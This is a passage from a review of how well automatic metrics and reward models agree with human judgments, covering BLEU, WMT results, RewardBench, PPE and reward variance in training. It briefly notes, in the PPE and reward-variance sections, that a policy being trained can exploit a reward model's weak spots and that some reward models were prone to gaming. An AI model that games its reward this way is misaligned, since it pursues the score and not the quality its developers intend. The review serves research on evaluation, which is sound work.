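BLEU's loose treatment of word order is one reason to expect such errors. If a translation has k words and b adjacent word pairs that match a reference, cutting it wherever a pair doesn't match gives pieces that can be rearranged in (k − b)! ways without lowering the score. One translation from the NIST evaluation had 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching pairs. That allows 8! = 40,320 arrangements, most of them gibberish. Callison-Burch and colleagues advised researchers to use BLEU for tracking changes to one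 system or comparing similar systems, and to avoid it for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human judgments from 34 papers. Reiter judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers ask whether a convenient measurement, such as the amount of virus in the blood, predicts how patients will fare. Reiter counted correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. The correlations were mostly medium or high for ranking translation systems, but poor for single texts and for generated text other than translations.

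Even the translation results varied widely from year to year. On English–German news, WMT reported a correlation of −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014, although the 2014 figure used a different correlation statistic. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with success at a practical task, and every correlation it reported was low or negative.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that rule-based systems explain much of the low agreement between metrics and human judges from 2006 to 2012. Few such systems were still entering WMT by 2016, and most metrics correlated highly with human judgments of the neural systems that came next. BLEU had hardly changed, so the objection from 2006 faded because the systems that caused it had mostly disappeared. BLEU may therefore still agree poorly with human judges on a new kind of system.

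### How one bad system can inflate a correlation

Mathur and colleagues also showed that some of the newer, higher correlations were misleading. This invented example shows why.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 72 | 33 |
| C | 74 | 30 |
| D | 76 | 32 |
| E | 20 | 10 |

The metric is useless for comparing systems A to D. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores is exactly 0, and it orders three of the six pairs correctly, the average result of random guessing. Including E raises the correlation to 0.99, but this shows only that the metric can detect a system so bad that nobody needs a metric to identify it.

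To find such outliers in WMT's 2019 data, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score was from the median, divided that distance by 1.483 times the median distance, and removed any system with a result above 2.5. In the example, E is 52 points from the median of 72, and the median distance is 2, so E's result is about 17.5. Removing the outliers from the WMT data changed the correlations a great deal.

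| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English→German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English→German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English→Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati→English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English→Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

YiSi-1 uses a language model to compare the translation with a reference, much as BERTScore does. YiSi-2 compares it with the source text instead, so it needs no reference. Across 22 English–German systems, YiSi-2 correlated with human judgments nearly as well as BLEU, but the correlation disappeared when two outliers were removed. An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation. For Gujarati, BLEU scored one bad system too high, and its correlation rose when that system was removed.

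Researchers responded by changing how they measure agreement. In 2021, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, named for the decision a developer faces with two versions of a system. Outliers distort this measure less than they distort Pearson correlation. In the example, adding E raises pairwise accuracy from 50% to 70%, while Pearson rises from 0 to 0.99. WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023.

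Pairwise accuracy treats a narrow call and an obvious one alike, so WMT has since moved to soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives a p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that nothing separates them. SPA is the average, over all pairs, of

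1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Suppose people's judgements slightly favour the first system (p = 0.45) and the metric's scores slightly favour the second (p = 0.55). The metric gets 0.90 for this pair, whereas pairwise accuracy would give it 0. If the metric's scores instead strongly favour the first system (p = 0.01), it gets only 0.56, although it ranks the two systems in the same order as people did.

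A better formula still can't correct for an odd selection of systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split MQM penalties into adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. They describe a set of systems by

β = variance of adequacy scores / (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores)

If three systems have adequacy penalties of 2, 4 and 6 and fluency penalties of 3, 3.5 and 4, β is 0.94. Adequacy then largely determines the human ranking, and a metric that ignores fluency can do very well. β differs substantially between WMT datasets, so a metric may do well one year and poorly the next because different systems entered. Shayegh and Kazemi propose weighting the systems to reach a chosen β. This makes the balance between adequacy and fluency explicit, but someone still has to choose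 it.

### Single texts and summaries

Outside translation, metrics have also been less reliable on single texts than on whole systems. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested a wide range of metrics on systems trained on data to generate text. They found the metrics reasonable for judging whole systems, a more favorable conclusion than Reiter's, but unreliable on single sentences. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also found low sentence-level correlation, and argued that this level matters more because it shows developers where a system goes wrong.

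The main summarization dataset of that period was SummEval (Fabbri and colleagues, 2021), which has 100 summaries from each of 17 systems. Three experts rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and metrics could compare each summary with 11 references. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated how often metrics ordered pairs of these systems correctly, and did the same for 261 systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019.

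| Metric | Translation pairs ordered correctly | Summary pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 90% | 67% |
| BLEU | 86% | – |
| ROUGE-4 | – | 70% |
| SUPERT (no reference) | – | 61% |

BERTScore beat the word-counting metric in translation but lost to it in summarization, so success on one task was a poor predictor of success on the other. The summarization figures are rough because 17 systems make only 136 pairs, and many of those pairs share a system. The summarizers also predate today's language models, so the figures are better evidence that metrics transfer badly between tasks than of how ROUGE or BERTScore would do now. Even so, agreeing with human judges on 70% of pairs is low for a system-level result with 11 references, since guessing would give 50%.

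### From "stop using BLEU" to the 2025 upset

The title of WMT's report on its 2022 metrics competition told researchers to stop using BLEU, on the grounds that neural metrics agreed better with human judges. In the 2025 competition, BLEU finished above the 2022 version of COMET, a neural metric.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems in each. Human raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure is SPA. The segment-level figure is how often the scorer and the human rater agreed on which of two translations of the same source was better, or that the two were tied.

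| Scorer | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Fitted to human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
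| COMET-22 | Fitted to human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Fitted to human ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, but simple reference-based metrics were best on individual segments. TASER-Ref, which has OpenAI's o3 reason about the translation with access to the reference, did well on both.

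CometKiwi's result is the most worrying for reward models because its design is so similar to theirs. It did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a metric deliberately built without access to the source text, so it cannot measure whether a translation is accurate.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the old metrics did. They checked whether SPA was responsible, but ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost the same scores. They point to the test material, which was deliberately difficult, came in paragraphs rather than sentences, and covered more languages and a wider range of quality than before. COMET-22 was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. It was also at a disadvantage because developers had tuned some of the competing translation systems on similar metrics. "Stop using BLEU" was sound advice for the 2022 data, but the 2025 results show that a learned metric can lose its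 lead when the texts and languages change.

The LLM judges' segment scores look too low to be explained by bad judgment alone. Sentinel-src never reads the translation, so it ties every pair, and its 0.193 is presumably the share of pairs that the human rater also tied. A scorer that guessed at random and never tied should then be right on about half of the other 81%, or 0.40. Claude 4 got 0.352, even though it was among the best at ranking systems. The most likely explanation is that these judges, like the ones Yang and colleagues tested, often give several translations the same score, and a tie counts as wrong whenever the human rater had a preference. Lavie and colleagues leave the question to further analysis. If ties are the cause, a judge that gives finer scores might do much better, but a judge that often ties is still a poor choice for best-of-n.

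References help only if they are good. In three language pairs, human raters placed the reference translation in the middle of the field, below many of the machines. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore were about 0.15 lower there than in pairs where the reference came first. COMET-22 lost 0.04, and several LLM judges that worked without a reference gained more than 0.1. (The languages differ in other ways too, so reference quality may not account for the whole gap.)

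Scorers also missed failures that a person would catch at once, such as translations into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian written in the wrong script. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could identify translations with a human score below 10. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were bad. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86% and the best scorer 74%. For Egyptian Arabic, the figures were 98% and 84%, but even Sentinel-src reached 76%, because so many of the translations were bad that a scorer could do fairly well by flagging all of them.

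### Metrics outside the domains they were trained on

Developers build and test most translation metrics on WMT data, so it is unclear how well the metrics work on other kinds of text. Earlier studies tended to change the annotators or the translation systems along with the domain, so they couldn't isolate the domain's effect. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, kept both fixed. Within each of three language pairs, the same annotators marked errors in the output of the same six systems on news, a domain the metrics had seen in training, and on two unseen technical domains. The dataset has 18,800 error spans.

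The metrics' apparent robustness to the change of domain largely disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues allowed for differences between annotators. Before that adjustment, the metrics' segment-level agreement was as high as 0.69. Noise in one person's ratings can hide a real difference between domains, and averaging several people's ratings raised agreement among the annotators by up to 0.11. On chemical texts, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for the human annotators.

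Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing how well a metric agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. An agreement of 0.8 is excellent if two experts also agree at 0.8, and mediocre if they agree at 0.96. The same caution applies to the older studies in this section, most of which reported only the metric's agreement with people.

### The argument from averaging

Papineni and colleagues defended BLEU by appealing to averaging, which they summed up as "quantity leads to quality". Wei and Jia turned this into a statistical argument, and their version is the best case for using imperfect metrics.

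Human ratings are right on average, but a small study may give the wrong answer by chance. A metric can score thousands of outputs, so chance hardly affects its average, but that average may be biased towards the wrong system. When two systems are similar in quality, chance error in a small human study can be a bigger danger than the metric's bias.

Suppose that system A is truly 1 point better than system B on a 100-point scale, and that the difference between their ratings on a single segment has a standard deviation of 30. If people rate 100 segments, the standard error of the average difference is 30/√100 = 3, and they will pick the wrong system about 37% of the time. A metric that gets a quarter of such close pairs wrong is the better guide. The human study would need about 410 segments to match it. (These numbers are invented, but Wei and Jia found the same thing in real translation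 data. Some metrics beat human evaluation when there were few human ratings or the systems were close in quality.)

At WMT 2020, the initial human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better. When the organisers repeated the evaluation, the new ratings agreed with the metrics. The quality of the raters matters as well as their number. Freitag and colleagues found that metrics built on pretrained language models could outperform WMT's crowd workers when both were compared with professional translators' MQM ratings.

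Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects a whole system, though, such as BLEU's against Systran. Wei and Jia separated the metrics' errors into those caused by bias, by noise in the human ratings and by the metric's own random variation. BLEU ordered 14.1% of translation pairs wrongly, and bias accounted for 12.7 points of that. For ROUGE on summaries, bias accounted for 29.4 points of a 29.6% error rate, so scoring more summaries would have barely reduced it.

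According to Lavie and colleagues, when two systems differ by 0.87 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to come from the choice of segments. But the gap has to reach 3.0 points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings differ significantly too. A significant gain of 1 BLEU point may well be a real difference in BLEU that people wouldn't notice.

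Newer work combines the two kinds of evidence. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, have people rate a small sample, run the metric on everything and estimate the difference between two systems as

λ × (average metric difference on the unrated segments) + average over the rated segments of (human difference − λ × metric difference)

The second part measures the metric's bias on the rated sample and corrects for it, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the metric is badly biased. Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Confidence intervals from the metric alone could be badly overconfident. The 95% intervals from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained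 it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The saving depends on how well the metric agrees with human ratings on single segments. If there are many more unrated segments than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences across segments. A metric with r = 0.63 would save about 40% of the ratings, and one with r = 0.3 would save only 9%. So poor segment-level agreement means more human ratings are needed, even to find out only which system is better.

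## Benchmark studies of reward models

Text-quality metrics appear most accurate when they rank whole systems by average score. Most reward-model benchmarks instead compare several responses to each prompt and measure how often the reward model scores the best one highest. This matches how developers use reward models. Even so, high benchmark accuracy is a good sign that a reward model will work well for best-of-n sampling and a much weaker sign that it will for reinforcement learning.

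### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that scores on RewardBench are close to saturation and that the benchmark's design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

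*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that real users had put to chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

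Some of that drop comes from the four-response format. A scorer that orders 92% of pairs correctly would pick the right response out of four about 78% of the time (0.92³) if its errors were independent, and more often if they clustered on the same prompts. Pairwise scores on RewardBench 2, which some papers report, are therefore not comparable with the official scores.

The Ties domain is the most original part of the benchmark. It has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both right answers score above the wrong one, but a policy would gain four times as much reward by switching from green to red as by switching from brown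 to green.

The table shows some of the leading scorers in Malik and colleagues' results. The average gives all six domains equal weight.

| Scorer | Average | Maths | Precise instructions | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (LLM judge) | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 |
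| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |

Skywork's model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it beat much larger general models everywhere except on maths, factuality and ties. In June 2026 it was still the highest-scoring ordinary reward model in the comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026). A version trained on 40 million preference pairs leads the table for another benchmark, RM-Bench, in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), with 96.0%. RM-Bench was meant as a harder alternative to RewardBench, so it may soon need replacing too. (Malik and colleagues' table dates from mid-2025 and leaves out today's strongest LLMs.)

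### Metrics and LLM judges on each other's tests

Gehrmann ran two small experiments to check whether reward-model researchers had overlooked useful metrics. One used the translation part of RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark. In this part, scorers have to pick the translation that people rated higher. The benchmark's developers had concluded that the hard pairs, where the ratings are close, needed "more sophisticated mechanisms". They had not tried a translation metric, so Gehrmann tested one, the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of hard pairs that each scorer ordered correctly.

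| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German→English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English→German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese→English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English→Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

CometKiwi won clearly on English–Chinese and came within a point of the best on English–German, but it did badly on translations into English. It averaged 68%, against 72% for GPT-4o. This is a narrower success than Gehrmann's summary suggests, though still impressive for such a small, old model. It did poorly at WMT in 2025, when the texts were harder and the languages more varied.

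The other experiment did the reverse and tested several LLMs on a metrics benchmark, SEAHORSE, which has over 100,000 human judgments of summaries. Gehrmann gave the LLMs the annotators' instructions and had them decide whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its source article. Their answers correlated with the human judgments at 0.42 to 0.50. A metric that SEAHORSE's developers had trained on data like the benchmark's reached 0.59.

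Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. The two LLMs may apply a similar standard of attribution that differs from the annotators'. The trained metric could learn the annotators' standard, including any quirks, so its lead may partly reflect annotation artifacts, as Gehrmann acknowledges. Gehrmann also cites a study in a similar setting in which LLM judges beat dedicated metrics. The safest conclusion is that in-domain ratings help a lot when the aim is to match a particular group of annotators. Neither experiment used a scorer as a training target.

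### PPE: checking a benchmark against trained models

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a language model with it and see whether people like the result. Because this is expensive, Frick, Li and colleagues looked for cheaper measures that would predict the outcome. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), they ran the direct test on nine reward models and compared the results with those measures. Their benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

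One part of PPE consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other part has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, in areas such as maths, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses sampled from the same model, so the right and wrong answers can look very similar.

For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the response it ranked highest with one drawn at random from its ranking. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes.

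The original Llama scored 1178 on the Arena's scale, and the best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216. But four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training with a reputable reward model had not made them more popular. One of those four was trained with a reward model that had 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the Arena scores best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker domains instead of its average. They suggest that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain during training. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

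PPE also includes a system-level test that compares a reward model's ranking of 20 LLMs with the human ranking. Athene-RM-70B's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human one, although the model agreed with only 67% of individual votes. Across reward models, this system-level agreement barely correlated with the results of training. Text-quality metrics show the same gap between system-level and segment-level agreement. For reward models, segment-level agreement is more useful for choosing a training target.

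All of these correlations come from nine reward models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and this interval doesn't account for picking the best of many measures after seeing the results. RewardBench was also at a disadvantage, because the reward models were chosen from those that already did well on it, which left little variation in their scores. The experiment is still unusually valuable because people judged the trained models.

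### Best-of-n is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models in place of people to get more data than human votes could provide. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each of the ten as the "true" judge and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 pairings.

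For each pairing they calculated how much of the possible improvement survived when they optimized against the substitute:

(quality after using the substitute − starting quality) / (quality after using the true judge − starting quality)

If the true judge's average score rises from 2 to 4 when optimized directly, but only to 3 when the substitute is optimized, the ratio of the two gains is 0.5. The substitutes' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. "Moderate" seems fairer, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

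The substitutes differed from the true judge mainly through random label noise. Real reward models also have systematic biases, such as scoring long answers too highly, which optimization can exploit more easily than random noise. So accuracy may well be a less reliable guide outside this experiment.

Malik and colleagues found a larger gap between the two methods. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of maths, coding and other skills. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with the results at 0.87. The models ranged from weak to strong, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get, as it does for text-quality metrics.

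Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models separately to train a language model with PPO. The language model started with an average test score of 54.1. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60, so a better benchmark score made little difference within that range. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, and these had started from a different base model than the language model or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

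### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

In this invented example, a policy has three possible answers to a prompt. Both reward models score answers from 0 to 1, but the accurate one uses most of that range for gibberish that this policy never writes.

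| Answer | Probability | True quality | Accurate model's reward | Flawed model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 100 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly, while the flawed model gets one wrong by scoring the bad answer above the middling one. The variance of the rewards, weighted by the answers' probabilities, is 0.00004 for the accurate model and 0.084 for the flawed one.

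In the simplest form of policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO, each training step changes an answer's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.507 under the accurate model, so the push towards the good answer is 0.1 × (0.52 − 0.507) = 0.0013. Under the flawed model the average is 0.14, and the push is 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.14) = 0.086, about 66 times as strong. One step of size 1 raises the policy's average true quality from 35 to 35.06 with the accurate model and to 35.31 with the flawed one. The flawed model's mistake reduces the gain, because it pushes the middling answer down harder than the bad one, but quality still rises about five times as fast as with the accurate model.

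The distances don't matter for best-of-n. The accurate model always picks the best answer in the sample, while the flawed one picks a bad answer whenever the sample contains only middling and bad ones. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n performance better.

Their main theorem is that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For example, a policy that often wrote gibberish would get a strong signal from the accurate model in the example above.

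Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and outputs from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The table shows the reward models trained only on Pythia's outputs and only on other models' outputs, along with ArmoRM and its compressed version.

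| Scorer | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true judge | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True judge | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The squeezed judge raised true quality more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned reward models worked better than the true judge. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the squeezed judge, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to raise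 true quality. They note that the correlation with accuracy isn't always negative.

High variance isn't enough either. In a further test with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised its score the most, but that model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. With longer training, quality under the learned reward models levelled off sooner than under the true judge and sometimes fell.

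The table also suggests that a leaderboard can favor the wrong reward model. Benchmarks usually contain other models' outputs, and on those, the more accurate of the two learned reward models was the one trained only on such outputs. Reward models of this kind did poorly when used in training and were prone to gaming. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that testing on the policy's own outputs didn't consistently improve predictions, possibly because their reward models had all learned from the same kinds of output.

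GRPO restores the size of the signal but also magnifies noise, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with GRPO and again found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another.

### Similar accuracy, different results

Later work has tried to improve accuracy as a measure. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that some scoring errors are harmless or even useful. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, so scoring that answer too low may help it find a better one. Their adjusted accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward, because training will not push the policy towards those responses.

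Researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They again used a reward model in place of human judges.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, coding and general ability, the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

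Lai and colleagues argue that accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is for training, because judges can make the right choice for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic of two replies to someone upset about a failed presentation, but do so because it has bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reasoning didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models they trained with, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained model at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of items with both the right choice and matching reasoning correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

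Those last figures are probably too good. There were few reward models, Lai and colleagues had trained some of them to do well on exactly this measure, and the accuracies on one benchmark all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. But the divergence between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B doesn't depend on the new measure. In a milder case of the same thing, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always give a better chatbot, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer answers while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable.

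There is fairly strong evidence that a reward model can agree well with human judgments and still be a poor training target. An accurate model can give too weak a signal, which slows training, and a model that is accurate on the benchmark can reward something that the policy learns to exploit. Accuracy still matters, since very inaccurate reward models do badly in most of these experiments, and it is a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling. The main gap in the evidence is human judgment of the trained models, which only Frick and colleagues collected on a large scale.

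### What the benchmarks took from metrics research

Reward-model benchmarks have used segment-level tests from the start, and PPE's results support that choice. RewardBench 2 is a segment-level test in WMT's sense because the outputs it compares all answer one prompt. Gehrmann describes it as closer to a system-level test because the scorer picks the best of several outputs.

Benchmarks differ in how they handle ties. Malik and colleagues gave ties their own domain in RewardBench 2, whereas Frick and colleagues left tied votes out of PPE's accuracy. Some studies that use RewardBench 2 drop the Ties domain, including Lai and colleagues' and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), whose judges must name one best response. They therefore omit the only part of the benchmark that checks the distances between scores.

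Gehrmann wants benchmarks to test calibration more generally. PPE includes measures of overconfidence, but they predicted training results less well than accuracy did. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a standard calibration error had a correlation of just 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results. These findings suggest that calibration is unlikely to predict training results well, though it may be useful for other reasons, such as comparing scores across prompts.

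Reward-model researchers have followed the lesson about using expert labels least. Frick and colleagues avoided both expert annotators and LLM judges because they feared bias, and relied instead on a large crowd and on programs that check answers. In translation, however, the crowd was the biased group, and it ranked an excellent human paraphrase last. Chatbot users may have similar biases, such as favouring attractive formatting. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on the checkable questions predicted them as well as before. Malik and colleagues checked every maths and safety item by hand, but for factuality they relied mainly on agreement between two LLMs, with spot checks.

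Frick and colleagues designed PPE so that they could refresh its votes, much as WMT collects new ratings each year. RewardBench 2 has a fixed set of responses, mostly from 20 models available by mid-2025. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters most for reinforcement learning. Accuracy at telling very good responses from average ones best predicted the results of PPO, while accuracy at telling average responses from poor ones best predicted the results of best-of-n. As policies improve, a fixed benchmark will contain fewer of the comparisons that a reward model has to get right in training.

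## Studies that compare scorers on weak and strong systems

When a scorer's agreement with people falls as outputs improve, there are three likely causes. The outputs may be so close in quality that even a good scorer has trouble ranking them. They may differ from the scorer's training data. Or they may be as good as the human references, so similarity to a reference no longer indicates quality. Training the scorer on new human ratings can help with unfamiliar outputs, and better translators can supply better references, but neither helps much when the outputs are nearly equal in quality.

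### What a narrower range does to a correlation

Suppose a metric has a correlation of r with human scores on a broad set of outputs. Someone then keeps only outputs of similar quality, which shrinks the standard deviation of the human scores to a fraction u of its former size. The expected correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

When the metric's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, differences in quality account for r² of that variance and noise for the other 1 − r². In the narrower set, quality contributes only r²u², while the noise stays the same. The share due to quality is therefore r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²), and r′ is its square root.

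With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.24 / √0.4176, or about 0.37.

| Spread of quality, compared with the broad set | 100% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Statisticians call this range restriction. The metric's typical error is the same in all four columns, so the falling correlation does not show that the metric has gotten worse. The lower correlation is still a problem for anyone choosing among similar outputs, because errors that hardly matter when comparing good and bad translations can decide the choice between good and very good ones.

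The formula also gives a rough test. If the correlation on strong outputs is far below r′, a narrower range can't be the whole explanation.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison et al., 2026) provides data for trying it. Specialists marked errors in 60 LLM translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, half from a theoretical treatise and half from a book of drug recipes. The treatise translations were nearly all good, with a mean score of 95.2 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 4.8. The recipe translations averaged 79.9, with a standard deviation of 26.2. The ratio of the two standard deviations, u, is about 0.18.

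| Metric | Recipes, observed | Treatise, predicted from the formula | Treatise, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| COMET | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

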